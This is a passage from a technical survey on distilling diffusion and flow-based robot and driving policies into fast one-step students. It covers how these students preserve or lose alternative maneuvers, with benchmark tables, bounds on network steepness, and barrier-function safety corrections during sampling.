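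Dong and colleagues sorted the failures by cause. When they cut another flow policy to a single step, 109 of its 145 failures looked like mode averaging, with the gripper stalling after it reached the object or wavering between two objects. Only three of the student's 45 failures looked like this. This is good evidence that the student does not average, but weaker evidence of coverage, because a policy that always chose the same valid maneuver would not stall either.

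### Maneuvers in a list

An engineer has to draw samples from any of these generators to find out which maneuvers are available. A mixture of experts gives every maneuver and its probability in a single pass through its networks. It consists of several simple policies, the experts, and a gating network that assigns each expert a probability for the current observation. For the van, one expert could output the path on the left and another the path on the right, each with a probability of one half.

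In *Variational Distillation of Diffusion Policies into Mixture of Experts*, Zhou, Blessing and colleagues (2024) train such a student from a diffusion policy. They also minimize the reverse KL, which they call mode-seeking in their presentation, *Variational Diffusion Distillation* (2024). Mode-seeking is useful for a mixture as long as different experts settle on different modes.

Write $\pi_k$ for expert $k$, $g_k$ for its probability under the gate, and $q$ for the teacher. Let $r_k(a,o)$ be an estimate of the probability that action $a$ came from expert $k$. Then

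$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,q) \;\le\; \sum_k g_k(o)\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_k}\big[\log \pi_k(a\mid o) + \log g_k(o) - \log r_k(a,o) - \log q(a\mid o)\big],$$

with equality when the estimates $r_k$ are exact. The right-hand side is a sum with one part per expert, so each expert can train separately while the $r_k$ stay fixed. Training needs only the gradient of $\log q$, which is the teacher's score.

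The term with $r_k$ pushes the experts apart. If two experts both go left, an action on the left is equally likely to have come from either, so $r_k$ is one half and each expert incurs a penalty of $\log 2$. If one moves to the right, where the other produces no actions, its penalty is zero. But if both start out identical, $r_k$ is one half everywhere and nothing separates them, so the initialization matters.

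Zhou and colleagues report that the method beat earlier distillation techniques and conventional ways of training mixtures on nine tasks. Its list can be no longer than the number of experts, and each expert does not necessarily represent a different maneuver, since two can share one side and a third can go unused. *Efficient Diffusion Transformer Policies with Mixture of Expert Denoisers for Multitask Learning* (2024) describes this problem in a related design, where the experts are parts of a denoising network. In some experiments, only a few of them were used. *CoRDE* (2026) tries to improve how experts are assigned by using both the meaning of the task and evidence from the actions.

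### One linear step in a learned space

Dynamic Neural Koopman distillation returns to matching individual noise inputs, but with a much smaller network. In Koopman theory, a complicated process can look linear when described with enough well-chosen quantities. *One-Step Offline Distillation of Diffusion-based Models via Koopman Modeling* (Berman, Naiman and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to images. An encoder turns noise into a list of numbers, a fixed matrix transforms the list, and a decoder turns the result into a picture.

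Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Neural Koopman Distillation for Fast Robot Control Using Diffusion Models*, let the matrix depend on what the robot observes:

$$h' = V\, \mathrm{diag}\big(\gamma(o)\big)\, V^{-1} h .$$

Here $h$ is the encoded noise and $h'$ is the encoded plan. The matrix $V$ is the same for every observation, and a small network computes the multipliers $\gamma(o)$. For example, a large multiplier on a wide street could let one component of the noise determine which side the plan takes, while a multiplier near zero on a narrow street could switch that component off. The encoder and decoder are nonlinear networks, so only the map from $h$ to $h'$ is linear.

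The student trains on at least 100,000 pairs of starting noise and the plan the teacher made from it, minimizing squared error. Unlike Flow Q-Learning's teacher, the DDPM teacher normally adds fresh noise at every step. The same starting noise can then lead to a plan that passes the van on either side, and minimizing squared error would again push the student toward a path in between.

The paper's timings are especially valuable because it runs several one-step students on the same RTX 5090. The table covers Push-T, with object positions as input, and Franka Kitchen, where a simulated arm completes up to four of seven chores.

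| Policy | Parameters on Push-T | Push-T | Time per plan | Kitchen | Time per plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion teacher (5 and 50 steps) | 68.9 million | 0.937 | 30.6 ms | 0.985 | 115.4 ms |
| Consistency Policy | 251.7 million | 0.927 | 11.8 ms | 0.857 | 12.0 ms |
| OneDP-S | 68.9 million | 0.923 | 6.2 ms | 0.975 | 6.4 ms |
| Koopman, fixed matrix | 1.1 million | 0.378 | 0.6 ms | 0.462 | 0.6 ms |
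| Koopman, matrix depends on observation | 2.4 million | 0.931 | 1.3 ms | 0.973 | 1.6 ms |

All four students use one network evaluation, yet their times differ by a factor of about 20 because their networks differ in size. OneDP and Consistency Policy inherit large networks from their teachers, while the Koopman student uses a new, small one. The comparison is imperfect because Zheng and colleagues had to write their own version of OneDP, and Consistency Policy had a different teacher. The close scores at the top also don't show whether the students kept all of the teacher's modes. The kitchen chores can be done in any order, and a student that always used the same order could score just as well.

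On a real Kinova arm that had to reach past obstacles, the student cut planning time from 151 ms to 4.08 ms. The average time to finish over 50 trials fell from 315 to 85 seconds. Zheng and colleagues observed the slow teacher making repeated corrections near the obstacle. The student's training includes no safety constraints.

### Students without a teacher

Training a one-step policy may not require a slow teacher model. Li, Sun and Chen train their One-Step Flow Policy directly on demonstrations. It learns the average velocity between any two points on the path from noise to action, so it can cover the whole path in one step. As in consistency distillation, an older copy of the network supplies the target, but the intermediate point comes from mixing noise into a demonstration rather than from a teacher's step.

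With the first loss alone, the one-step actions were too imprecise. A second loss compares the copy's predictions with and without the observation, and pushes the student toward actions typical of that observation. This makes the actions more precise, but it could also concentrate the policy on the most common maneuver, though the experiments do not measure that.

Across 56 simulated tasks, the policy succeeded 71.6 percent of the time with one sampling step, compared with 66.4 percent for a 100-step diffusion policy, 62.4 percent for OneDP and 54.7 percent for Consistency Policy. Some of its lead over OneDP may come from starting each plan from the previous one, which improves its results at any number of steps. It produces a plan in 17.58 ms, 183 times faster than the 100-step policy, which takes 3,226 ms. Going from 100 evaluations to one explains at most a factor of 100, so the baseline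 must also be slower for some other reason.

In *Drift-Based Policy Optimization* (Gao, Shen and colleagues, 2026), the policy generates several action chunks for each observation. Training shifts each chunk slightly toward the demonstrated action and away from the policy's other chunks, then teaches the network to output the shifted chunk. This attraction and repulsion cancel out if the generated actions already have the same distribution as the demonstrations. The repulsion serves the same purpose as OneDP's second score network but doesn't require an extra network.

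On 12 simulated tasks, this policy averaged 0.83 in one evaluation, while a diffusion policy averaged 0.79 with 100. On a real robot with two UR5 arms, it took 9.5 ms per plan and succeeded in 123 of 150 attempts, compared with 89 for another one-step policy. (The paper's introduction gives the success rate as 75 percent instead of 82.)

The repulsion can preserve several modes only if the data contains several actions for similar observations, but most datasets pair each observation with exactly one action. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (Chew Chia, 2026) cites earlier findings that diffusion policies trained on sparse data memorize that one action. A slow teacher may therefore have lost the alternatives before distillation, and a student that matches it perfectly will not recover them.

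Chew Chia's remedy is to return to some observations and query the demonstrator several times at each. More actions per observation gave a policy closer to the demonstrator's distribution on a synthetic task, and they made choosing the best of several samples much more effective on a simulated truck-unloading task. Repeated querying is easy when the demonstrator is a program but hard when it is a human driver, who meets each traffic scene once. Measuring what a student has lost starts with sampling the teacher repeatedly in the same scene.

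### Comparing the one-step methods

The latencies in the table below can't be used to rank the methods, because they come from different computers and include different stages. For example, OneDP takes 16 ms on a V100 in its own paper and 7 ms on an RTX 5090 in Zheng and colleagues' version for camera images. Success rates from separate papers are also hard to compare. Consistency Policy scores 0.93 on Push-T in one of these studies and 16.3 percent on eight tasks in another. The fairest comparisons are within a single paper, such as the RTX 5090 timings above, but even there the new method's developers tuned the baselines. These tests used robots, mostly simulated, rather than cars.

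| Method | Training objective | Evaluations per plan | Latency | Modes | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OneDP-S | Reverse KL, from two scores | 1 | 16 ms, V100 | May drop some | 6 simulated benchmarks, 4 real tasks |
| OneDP-D | Reverse KL, from the teacher's score | 1 | 16 ms, V100 | One action per observation | Same as OneDP-S |
| SDM Policy | Reverse KL, with two teacher copies | 1 | 16 ms, A100 | May drop some | 57 simulated tasks |
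| Implicit maximum likelihood | Nearest-neighbor distance in both directions | 1 | 8 ms, RTX 3070 | Covers those among the teacher's 16 samples, in loose proportions | 8 simulated and 5 real tasks |
| Mixture of experts | Reverse KL, split by expert | 1 | – | Explicit, at most one per expert | 9 tasks |
| Koopman student | Squared error on pairs of noise and plan | 1 | 1.3–1.8 ms on Push-T, RTX 5090 | May average if the teacher's sampler is random | Simulated running, Push-T and kitchen tasks, 1 real task |
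| One-Step Flow Policy | Consistency and guidance, no teacher | 1, or more for accuracy | 17.6 ms | May favor common actions | 56 simulated tasks, plus 4 with pi-0.5 |
| Drift-based policy | Attraction and repulsion, no teacher | 1 | 9.5 ms, complete system | Can keep several if the data shows them | 12 and 37 simulated tasks, real two-armed robot |

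## How many maneuvers a fast policy can keep, and when that matters

Training can make a student drop a maneuver its teacher had, but some limits apply however well the training goes. Ordinary neural networks are continuous, so a small enough change in the input makes only a small change in the output. But on the street with the van, the output has to jump from a path on one side of the van to a path on the other.

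### Where a deterministic policy must fail

Suppose the van can stop anywhere across the width of the street, and a deterministic policy passes it on the left when it is one meter right of the street's center and on the right when it is one meter left of center. As the van's position shifts from the first to the second, the car's planned offset from the van goes from 2.5 meters to −2.5. If the offset changes continuously, it is zero for some van position in between, and the car drives into a van stopped there.

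The same argument works for complete paths. Every valid path on the left is some distance from every valid path on the right, so a policy whose output changes continuously with the scene must pass through invalid paths to switch sides. This is true however the policy is trained. SRPO can teach a policy to commit to one side in most scenes, but if the policy goes left in some scenes and right in others, it still produces an invalid path in some scenes between them.

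Such scenes can be very rare. Suppose any path within two meters of the van's center hits it. If the planned offset changes by 10 meters for every meter the van moves, the dangerous van positions span 40 centimeters. At 400 meters per meter, they span one centimeter. The car also moves between plans, so the scene it sees may change enough to leave the dangerous range before the car reaches the van. But close to the switching point, small changes in the observation can flip the plan from side to side and make the car waver.

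A policy that always passes on the left has no such scenes, but it fails when the left is blocked. A planner can also avoid them by computing a left path and a right path separately and following the one with the higher score, because that choice can switch abruptly from one path to the other.

### How steep the map from noise to plan must be

A policy with a noise input can produce both maneuvers for the same observation, but some noise values still produce paths between the two, as with the consistency student.

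Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, turned this into a bound on the number of modes. Fix one observation and let the policy turn standard Gaussian noise into an action. Its steepness $L$ is the largest ratio between a change in the action and the change in the noise that caused it. Let $D$ be the smallest distance between actions that belong to different modes, and let $N_\tau$ be the number of modes that the policy produces with a probability above $\tau$. Then

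$$N_\tau \le 1 + \left\lfloor \frac{2\left(\sqrt{2\pi}\,|\Phi^{-1}(\tau)|+1\right)}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\tau}\cdot\frac{L}{D} \right\rfloor ,$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal number is below $x$. For two modes that each have a probability above 0.4, the fraction in front of $L/D$ is about 3.26, so $L/D$ has to be at least 0.31.

This is a weak requirement, because the last step of the proof gives up a lot of precision. The step before it gives a much stronger one. Noise values that lead left and noise values that lead right must lie at least $D/L$ apart, or the output would have to change faster than $L$ allows. If we widen each set by half that distance, the two still don't overlap. A theorem about Gaussian distributions, the isoperimetric inequality, says that widening a set of probability $\tau$ by $r$ raises its probability to at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(\tau)+r)$. Two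 sets that don't overlap cannot have a total probability above one, so

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(0.4)+\frac{D}{2L}\right) \le 1 ,$$

which requires $L/D$ to be at least 1.97, about six times the value from the published formula.

The same reasoning shows how many plans must fall between two equally likely modes. The most efficient arrangement puts all the left-going noise beyond one flat boundary and all the right-going noise beyond a parallel one, with a strip of width $D/L$ between them. The strip is centered on zero, where Gaussian noise is densest, so the share of draws that land in it is at least

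$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{D}{2L}\right)-1 \;\approx\; 0.4\,\frac{D}{L}$$

when $L$ is much larger than $D$.

| $L/D$ | Smallest share of plans between the modes | Average interval at ten fresh draws a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 0.26 seconds |
| 10 | 4% | 2.5 seconds |
| 100 | 0.4% | 25 seconds |
| 1,000 | 0.04% | about 4 minutes |

These minimum shares assume a network that is as steep as possible exactly where it needs to be, and a real network will usually do worse. The intervals apply only while the road offers two equally likely options and the planner draws new noise every time. A planner that starts from its previous plan runs the risk less often. A single bad plan does not necessarily cause a crash, because a car that replans ten times a second follows it for only a tenth of a second.

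The bound applies to the whole map from noise to plan, so it covers both slow and fast samplers. Any fresh noise the sampler adds between steps counts as more input. Many steps can still help. If each of ten steps doubles the distance between two nearby plans, the full sampler multiplies it by about a thousand, whereas a one-step student has to produce the same increase in a single pass. Training methods that favor smooth networks make this harder, as Datres and colleagues point out. A mixture-of-experts student is exempt from the bound because it draws an expert from a list, so its output can jump between plans.

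### Steepness in practice

Datres and colleagues measured steepness on four simulated navigation tasks with two, four or 16 valid routes. Each policy received one image of the starting scene and planned a full 60-point path, without replanning. A path succeeded if it avoided the obstacles, ended at a valid goal and was not suspiciously short. To estimate steepness, they took pairs of noise inputs that led to different routes, moved from one input to the other in 100 steps, and recorded how abruptly the path changed.

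| Task | Routes | Flow policy (10 steps): $L/D$ | Success | Diffusion policy (100 steps): $L/D$ | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 2 | 7.9 | 94% | 7.7 | 100% |
| Sequential | 4 | 17.7 | 91% | 20.6 | 89% |
| Radial | 16 | 2.6 | 49% | 3.5 | 44% |
| Corridor | 16 | 1.7 | 44% | 2.1 | 41% |

Both policies are steeper on the tasks where they succeed more often. This fits the theory, but the tasks where they succeed less often also have many more routes. More routes mean more borders between them, and each border adds plans that belong to no route. Four tasks are therefore too few to isolate the effect of steepness.

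With a steepness of 7.7, at least 5 percent of paths in the Circle task should fall between the two expert routes, but the diffusion policy almost never failed. The measurement probably explains much of this discrepancy. The path switched routes between adjacent grid points, so 7.7 is close to the highest value the grid allows, and the true steepness may be far greater. Paths slightly off an expert route also count as valid, which narrows the gap the network has to cross.

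The two 16-route tasks also show that mode coverage is a poor measure of safety. A route counts as covered once a single successful path follows it, so the policies covered 95 to 99 percent of the routes even though more than half of all paths failed. Of the points on lines between noise inputs, 53 to 59 percent gave invalid paths.

Using 100 steps instead of ten made little difference to either measure. Datres and colleagues did not test distilled students, but they did test one-pass policies with a random input. One was a conditional variational autoencoder, which learns to summarize each demonstrated action in a few hidden numbers and to rebuild the action from those numbers and the observation. When the robot acts, random numbers replace the summary. This policy succeeded in 96, 94, 48 and 47 percent of attempts on the four tasks, in the table's order, about as often as the slow samplers.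 On standard robot benchmarks, it averaged 31.7 plans a second, compared with 5.9 for the flow policy and 33.8 for a deterministic one, so a random input adds almost no time if the policy needs only one pass.

Such a policy can still lose its modes in training. The training loss includes a penalty, with weight $\beta$, that keeps the hidden numbers close to random ones so that random numbers can replace them after training. The penalty grows with the information the hidden numbers carry. Recording which route the demonstrator took requires $\ln 2$, or 0.69 units, for two equally likely routes and $\ln 4$, or 1.39, for four. If $\beta$ is too large, the hidden numbers lose this information and the policy averages the routes. On the four-route task, the success rate was 94 percent with $\beta = 0.01$, 73 percent with $\beta = 0.02$ and zero with $\beta = 0.04$. ACT, a widely used robot policy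 of this type, has a default weight of 10, which Datres and colleagues expect to leave only one mode.

### Regression with the same networks

A policy that can represent several modes is useful for three reasons. It can learn from demonstrators who disagree without averaging their actions. When it acts, it can choose one good mode and stay with it. It can also keep other maneuvers in reserve in case something rules out its first choice. Only this last use requires the finished policy to offer more than one maneuver for the same observation.

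Diffusion policies became popular partly because they outperformed regression policies, which are trained with squared error to give one output. Pan and colleagues tested whether that advantage comes from representing multiple modes. They trained both kinds of policy with identical networks on 28 common benchmarks, because earlier comparisons had often given the diffusion policy a better network. To turn a flow policy into a regression policy, they fixed its noise input and noise level at zero. Regression did about as well on most benchmarks, including those with camera images and language instructions. The flow policy led by more than 5 percent on only a handful, mainly tasks that demand high precision, such as hanging a tool on a frame.

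They then changed the noise that a trained flow policy receives.

| Noise given to the policy | Tool Hang | Kitchen | Push-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Fixed at zero | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Random, with 64 sampled actions averaged | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Averaging the sampled actions would ruin a policy that often chose between two distinct maneuvers, but here it scored only two to four points lower than using random noise. When Pan and colleagues looked at states chosen for their ambiguity, the sampled actions formed a single cluster. In Push-T, every sample went around the same side of the block.

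This contradicts the even split that Chi and colleagues showed for the same task. Training time may be part of the reason. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) reports that an ordinary diffusion policy concentrates on fewer modes as training goes on. Its diffusion policy took the less common side in only 2.4 percent of Push-T attempts.

Disagreement between demonstrators may still matter more than Pan and colleagues suggest. They retrained both policies on Tool Hang with demonstrations from a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in a given state. The flow policy's lead shrank from 20 points (0.78 against 0.58) to eight (0.72 against 0.64). They stress that a lead remained, so modes cannot fully explain it. But more than half of the lead disappeared, plausibly because the human demonstrations were inconsistent, whether through separate modes or just more scatter.

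### Two evaluations without randomness

If the flow policy's advantage doesn't come from representing several modes, a deterministic policy should be able to match it. Pan and colleagues built one, the minimal iterative policy (MIP), which makes a rough guess and then refines it. Both evaluations use the same network $\pi$, trained with

$$\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\,\|\pi(o,0,0)-a\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|\pi(o,\,0.9a+0.1z,\,0.9)-a\|^2 .$$

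The first term is ordinary regression. In the second, the network receives the demonstrated action $a$, scaled down and mixed with a little noise $z$, and learns to recover $a$. At run time, the network uses no noise. It produces a first guess $\hat a_0 = \pi(o,0,0)$ and then the final action $\pi(o,\,0.9\hat a_0,\,0.9)$.

MIP used two evaluations and roughly matched a flow policy that used nine. On three difficult simulated tasks, its average success rates were 0.46, 0.69 and 0.88, while the flow policy's were 0.40, 0.73 and 0.70. A two-step student distilled from a flow policy scored 0.32, 0.58 and 0.26, and took twice as long to train. Removing either the training noise or the second evaluation eliminated MIP's advantage over regression. Pan and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from refining an action in several supervised steps, with noise added in training to make the refinement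 robust. They also found that MIP and the flow policy produced more plausible actions than regression in states slightly outside the training data, but cannot yet explain why.

MIP does not solve the van problem. If half the drivers go left, the first guess is zero, and by symmetry an ideal second evaluation also returns zero. If 70 percent go left, the first guess is one meter to the left, which still hits the van, but the second evaluation may correct the guess. Its input is 0.9 meters, for which an ideal network would return 2.5 meters, the position of the drivers who went left. However, the training inputs for that evaluation cluster around 2.25 meters on either side, so a real network has not been trained on inputs near 0.9 and may respond differently.

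### Most benchmarks offer little choice

The results make sense if the benchmarks rarely present two valid actions for the same observation. Datres and colleagues estimated how often they do. For a given state, they collected similar states from other demonstrations and counted the separate clusters, or modes, among the actions the demonstrators took next. On the navigation tasks with two, four and 16 routes, they found 2.0, 4.0 and 15.9 to 16.0 modes.

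| Dataset | Average modes, next 10 actions | Average modes, next 30 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 1.07 | 1.01 |
| Franka Kitchen | 1.14 | 1.23 |
| UR3 block pushing | 1.14 | 1.16 |
| LIBERO | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Meta-World | 1.04 | 1.07 |

Researchers have used several of these datasets to show that their policies can handle multiple modes. A dataset can average close to one option per state and still contain important choices. If one state in seven offers two options and the rest offer one, the average is 1.14. Passing a stopped van takes a few seconds of an hour's drive, so it would barely change the average over the hour.

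Regression again did well on these tasks. In block pushing, it completed an average of 1.99 of two goals, while the flow policy completed 1.61 at its best checkpoint and 0.47 at the end of training. Regression succeeded 93.6 percent of the time on LIBERO, and the flow policy 92.3 percent. The flow policy did better on Push-T with object positions, scoring 0.83 to regression's 0.72.

More surprisingly, deterministic policies also varied their behavior. The kitchen demonstrations complete the chores in different orders, and Pan and colleagues found that, over 1,000 attempts, regression and MIP varied the order about as much as the flow policy did. In block pushing, Datres and colleagues measured the variety in the regression policy's orders at 0.98 bits, where one bit means an even split between two orders.

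The order varies because each attempt starts from a slightly different observation. Pan and colleagues argue that demonstrations are sparse compared with the number of possible observations, so the training data seldom contains two conflicting actions for nearly the same observation. A network can then fit the data by switching steeply between the demonstrated actions. In their measurements, the regression policy's actions changed somewhat more steeply than the flow policy's on all three tasks they tested. The continuity argument still applies, but the observations that lead to bad actions occupy a narrow range, and a robot that replans often can move out of it.

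Varied behavior across many runs is therefore weak evidence that a policy can represent several modes. To test this, an engineer has to sample the policy repeatedly with the same observation.

### Grasping on either side of a tumor

Regression fails when conflict between demonstrations is unavoidable. Datres and colleagues created such a task using a surgical robot and an artificial abdomen. The robot had to grasp a piece of bowel without touching a marked area that represented a tumor or other delicate tissue. Either side of the mark was safe to grasp. The researchers collected 45 demonstrations for each side, and the policy observed only four numbers: the position of the instrument's tip and whether the gripper was open. Demonstrations for both sides passed through similar observations, so there were no small differences a network could use to tell them apart.

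Each policy made 20 attempts. Variety is again in bits, with zero meaning that the policy always chose the same side.

| Policy | Successes | Grasps of the marked area | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Autoencoder that collapsed to one side | 17 | 2 | 0 |
| Conditional variational autoencoder | 17 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Flow matching | 19 | 1 | 1.00 |

The regression policy averaged the two grasps and aimed for the delicate tissue every time. The autoencoder in the second row lost one of the grasps during training but still succeeded in 85 percent of attempts. Flow matching used both grasps equally often and had only two more successes, a difference that could easily be chance. Avoiding the average produced the large benefit here, and a policy with only one valid grasp got nearly all of it.

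That result supports the idea behind extracting a deterministic policy from a diffusion model, but it doesn't show that any particular method will find a valid mode. The one-sided autoencoder had a random input and settled on one side by accident. SRPO is designed to settle on one side, though its averaging over noise levels can pull the policy back to the middle. The task was also static, with both grasps available throughout, so the robot never needed the one it had given up.

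### Adding noise only where demonstrations diverge

A robot may need a choice of actions for only a small part of a task. Jia, An and colleagues (2026), in *MARS Policy*, use this to save time. Their policy starts the sampler from a mixture of the robot's recent actions $h$ and random noise $\epsilon$:

$$a_{\text{start}} = (1-w)\,h + w\,\epsilon .$$

A small network predicts the weight $w$ from the current observation, separately for each dimension of the action. When only one continuation is sensible, $w$ can be close to zero, and the sampler starts near the right action and needs only one step. When several are sensible, $w$ rises and the sampler takes more steps, up to a fixed maximum.

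Without a constraint, training would push $w$ to zero everywhere, because recent actions are an easier starting point than noise. To prevent this, Jia and colleagues look up demonstrations with similar recent actions, measure how much their next actions differ, and penalize the policy if its starting points are less spread out than those next actions. Because this test compares past actions and not scenes, it can count a difference between scenes as a real choice. For example, two drivers may both have been going straight before one turned at a junction and the other stayed on a highway. This error adds unnecessary noise, which makes the policy slower but does not remove modes.

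On real robots, the policy took about 5 ms per plan, compared with 28 ms for flow matching and 3 ms for a deterministic policy that always starts from recent actions. Jia and colleagues report a 16.67 percent improvement in average success rate over flow matching across four tasks with two valid strategies each, such as lifting a cup by its handle or its rim. The policy split its attempts between the two strategies about as evenly as flow matching did, or slightly more evenly. Two of the tasks, including the cup task, had only ten attempts per policy, so the gain in speed is more certain than the gain in success rate.

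Despite its low latency, the policy has a drawback for real-time use. It takes the most steps at a fork, so its plans are slowest when the robot has to make a decision, much as UniAD's were slowest when an obstacle was ahead. An engineer would have to set the deadline for the maximum number of steps.

In one of their tests, a navigation task with four gaps, 100 runs of a flow policy used the gaps 20, 24, 29 and 24 times. Adding a loss that compares the policy's output directly with the demonstration changed the counts to 10, 36, 40 and 4, so the policy used the middle gaps more and the outer gaps less. This matters for distillation because a direct comparison with recorded actions can shift a policy toward central maneuvers long before it averages them completely. Jia and colleagues weaken this loss wherever $w$ is high, and Reddy and colleagues apply their student's version only at low noise.

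### Driving planners that need one pass

The benchmarks in these studies mostly involve robot arms. For driving, nuPlan allows a comparison of DiffusionPlanner with two one-pass planners, PlanTF and PLUTO. PlanTF outputs a single path. *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles* (2025) describes how PLUTO generates several paths, each with a confidence score, which a rule-based stage then simulates and compares. The table gives Reddy and colleagues' results without any rule-based stage.

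| Planner | Time per plan | Validation, replayed traffic | Validation, reactive traffic | Difficult scenes, replayed traffic | Difficult scenes, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF | 4.51 ms | 84.27 | 76.95 | 69.70 | 61.61 |
| PLUTO | 9.19 ms | 88.89 | 78.11 | 70.03 | 59.74 |
| DiffusionPlanner | 100.91 ms | 89.87 | 82.80 | 75.99 | 69.22 |
| Two-step student | 18.41 ms | 90.01 | 82.13 | 76.01 | 67.34 |

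DiffusionPlanner scores higher than both one-pass planners in every column. Its lead over PLUTO is about one point in the validation scenes with replayed traffic and more than nine in the difficult scenes with reactive traffic. The larger lead is weak evidence that representing several maneuvers helps when other drivers respond, because PLUTO also represents several and scores lower than PlanTF in the difficult reactive scenes. The planners also differ in their networks, inputs and training data. For instance, only PLUTO receives precomputed reference paths.

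To find out how much of the lead comes from diffusion, researchers would need to train DiffusionPlanner's own network as a regression policy, in a test like the one on robot benchmarks. The closest existing test is in *ConsistencyPlanner*, where a planner with the same encoder but no noise input drove almost as well.

nuPlan pauses the simulation during planning, so its scores also don't reflect the differences in planning speed. In reactive validation scenes, DiffusionPlanner scores 5.9 points higher than PlanTF but takes 96 ms longer per plan, so its lead could be smaller in real time.

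The timings may also leave out some work. *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving* (2023), which introduced PlanTF, gives its running time as 155 ms, about 34 times as long as Reddy and colleagues' figure. The 155 ms includes extracting map and traffic features in Python. If Reddy and colleagues' figure excludes that step, all four planners in the table would need extra time, and the ratios between them would shrink. On a computer where feature extraction takes 150 ms, any planner would miss a 100 ms deadline, however fast it ran.

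The rule-based stage changes the scores more than the choice of planner does. In difficult reactive scenes, it raises PLUTO's score from 59.74 to 76.88 and DiffusionPlanner's from 69.22 to 82.00. The scores don't measure how often the rules switch to a different maneuver rather than only adjusting the speed or position.

### Keeping a maneuver in reserve

A deterministic policy can switch sides when the scene changes. If the gap to the left of the van closes, the next observation is different, and a policy trained on similar scenes can go right. But it cannot produce a second plan for the same observation, so if a critic rejects its path, running the network again gives the same path.

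A policy with a noise input can offer alternatives, and the proportions then matter. Suppose the right side is the only safe one, the policy goes right with probability $p$, and the planner draws $K$ candidates. The chance that at least one of them goes right is

$$1-(1-p)^K .$$

Reddy and colleagues' student model draws 32 candidates. For a 95 percent chance that at least one comes from a given mode, $p$ must be about 9 percent. In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*'s Push-T baseline, the less common side has a share of 2.4 percent. With $p$ at that value, the chance is 54 percent, so nearly half of the batches would contain no sample from a mode that the policy can still produce. If $p$ is zero, drawing more candidates doesn't help.

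Chew Chia makes a similar point about later training. Reinforcement learning can improve a policy by trying actions and repeating the ones that work, but it may not reach the demonstrator's level unless the initial policy gives the demonstrator's actions enough probability. A policy that has settled on one side of the van will rarely try the other, even if the other would have been better. The missing mode then limits how much the extra training can improve the policy, even though it may not have lowered the score beforehand.

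Keeping spare maneuvers can also lower the ordinary success rate. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* changes how training pairs noise with demonstrated actions, so that different modes keep separate noise inputs. In Push-T, this raised the share of attempts using the less common side from 2.4 to 35 percent, with about the same success rate. At 35 percent, a batch of 32 includes that side almost every time. On two tasks with four modes each, the method kept all four, while the ordinary policy lost some entirely. But the success rate fell from 100 to 93 percent when placing a shoe and from 87 to 73 percent when rotating an object with a QR code. If the robot never needs the other maneuvers, the ordinary policy is the better choice for those two tasks.

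## Safety checks before and after distillation

A backup maneuver helps only if the car can detect that its first plan is unsafe. Some diffusion planners check for this during denoising and correct the unfinished plan at every step. Distillation removes most or all of those steps, so the check has to happen somewhere else.

### Correcting a plan while it forms

Guidance is the simplest way to add a constraint during sampling. At each step, the sampler shifts the plan in the direction that lowers a penalty, such as a penalty for being close to an obstacle. This makes safe plans more likely but does not guarantee them, because the network's own updates can undo the shift. *Constrained Diffusers for Safe Planning and Control* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) adds constraints on the distribution of plans as a whole, also without retraining the model.

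*SafeDiffuser* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is designed to guarantee that each plan is safe. The method needs a barrier function $b$ that is positive at safe positions, zero on the boundary and negative in the forbidden region. If the car hits the van whenever it passes within two meters of the van's center, then $b(x) = x^2 - 4$ is a barrier function, where $x$ is the car's offset from that center in meters.

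At each denoising step, the network proposes a velocity $u$ for every waypoint in the plan, meaning how fast that waypoint should move as the noise decreases. SafeDiffuser replaces $u$ with the closest velocity $v$ that satisfies a safety condition:

$$\min_v \|v-u\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla b(x)\cdot v + \varepsilon\,\big(b(x)-\gamma\big) \ge 0 .$$

This is a quadratic program, an optimization with a squared objective and linear constraints. The number $\varepsilon$ sets how quickly an unsafe waypoint must become safe, and $\gamma$ is a small safety margin.

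With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\gamma = 0$, the condition at an offset of three meters is $6v + 5 \ge 0$, so the waypoint may move toward the van no faster than 0.83. At two meters it cannot move closer, and at one meter it must move away at 1.5 or faster. At zero the gradient vanishes and no velocity satisfies the condition, so the program has no solution on the line straight through the van.

### The guarantee and its price

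If the condition holds throughout denoising, then after a total denoising time $N$

$$b_{\text{end}} \ge \gamma - (\gamma - b_{\text{start}})\,e^{-\varepsilon N}.$$

A waypoint that starts at $b=-3$ ends up safe if $\varepsilon N = 5$ and $\gamma$ is at least 0.02. If $\varepsilon N$ is only 1, $\gamma$ must be at least 1.75, which forces the car much farther from the van. Raising $\varepsilon$ would avoid this, but the proof assumes small denoising steps, and a large $\varepsilon$ makes the corrections large.

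The preprint, *SafeDiffuser* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023), depended even more directly on having many sampling steps. Its safety condition had no margin, so it only brought an unsafe waypoint up to the boundary, and the sampler's random noise had to carry the waypoint across. If each step has a 10 percent chance of doing so, the waypoint crosses 99.5 percent of the time with 50 steps remaining and 19 percent of the time with two.

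The guarantee covers only the waypoints in the plan. Xiao and colleagues leave the motion between them to a lower-level controller. The guarantee also requires a known, differentiable barrier function, and it assumes that the planner's estimate of the obstacle's position is correct and that the robot follows the plan.

Tests of the method used a simulated maze with two added obstacles and 256 denoising steps. A barrier value of −1 corresponds to the center of an obstacle.

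| Planner | Average time per step | Lowest barrier value | Task score | Plans with a trapped point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diffusion | 6 ms | −0.98 | 1.598 | – |
| Strict correction, numerical solver | 106 ms | 0.01 | 1.519 | 100% |
| Strict correction, closed form | 7 ms | 0.01 | 1.536 | 100% |
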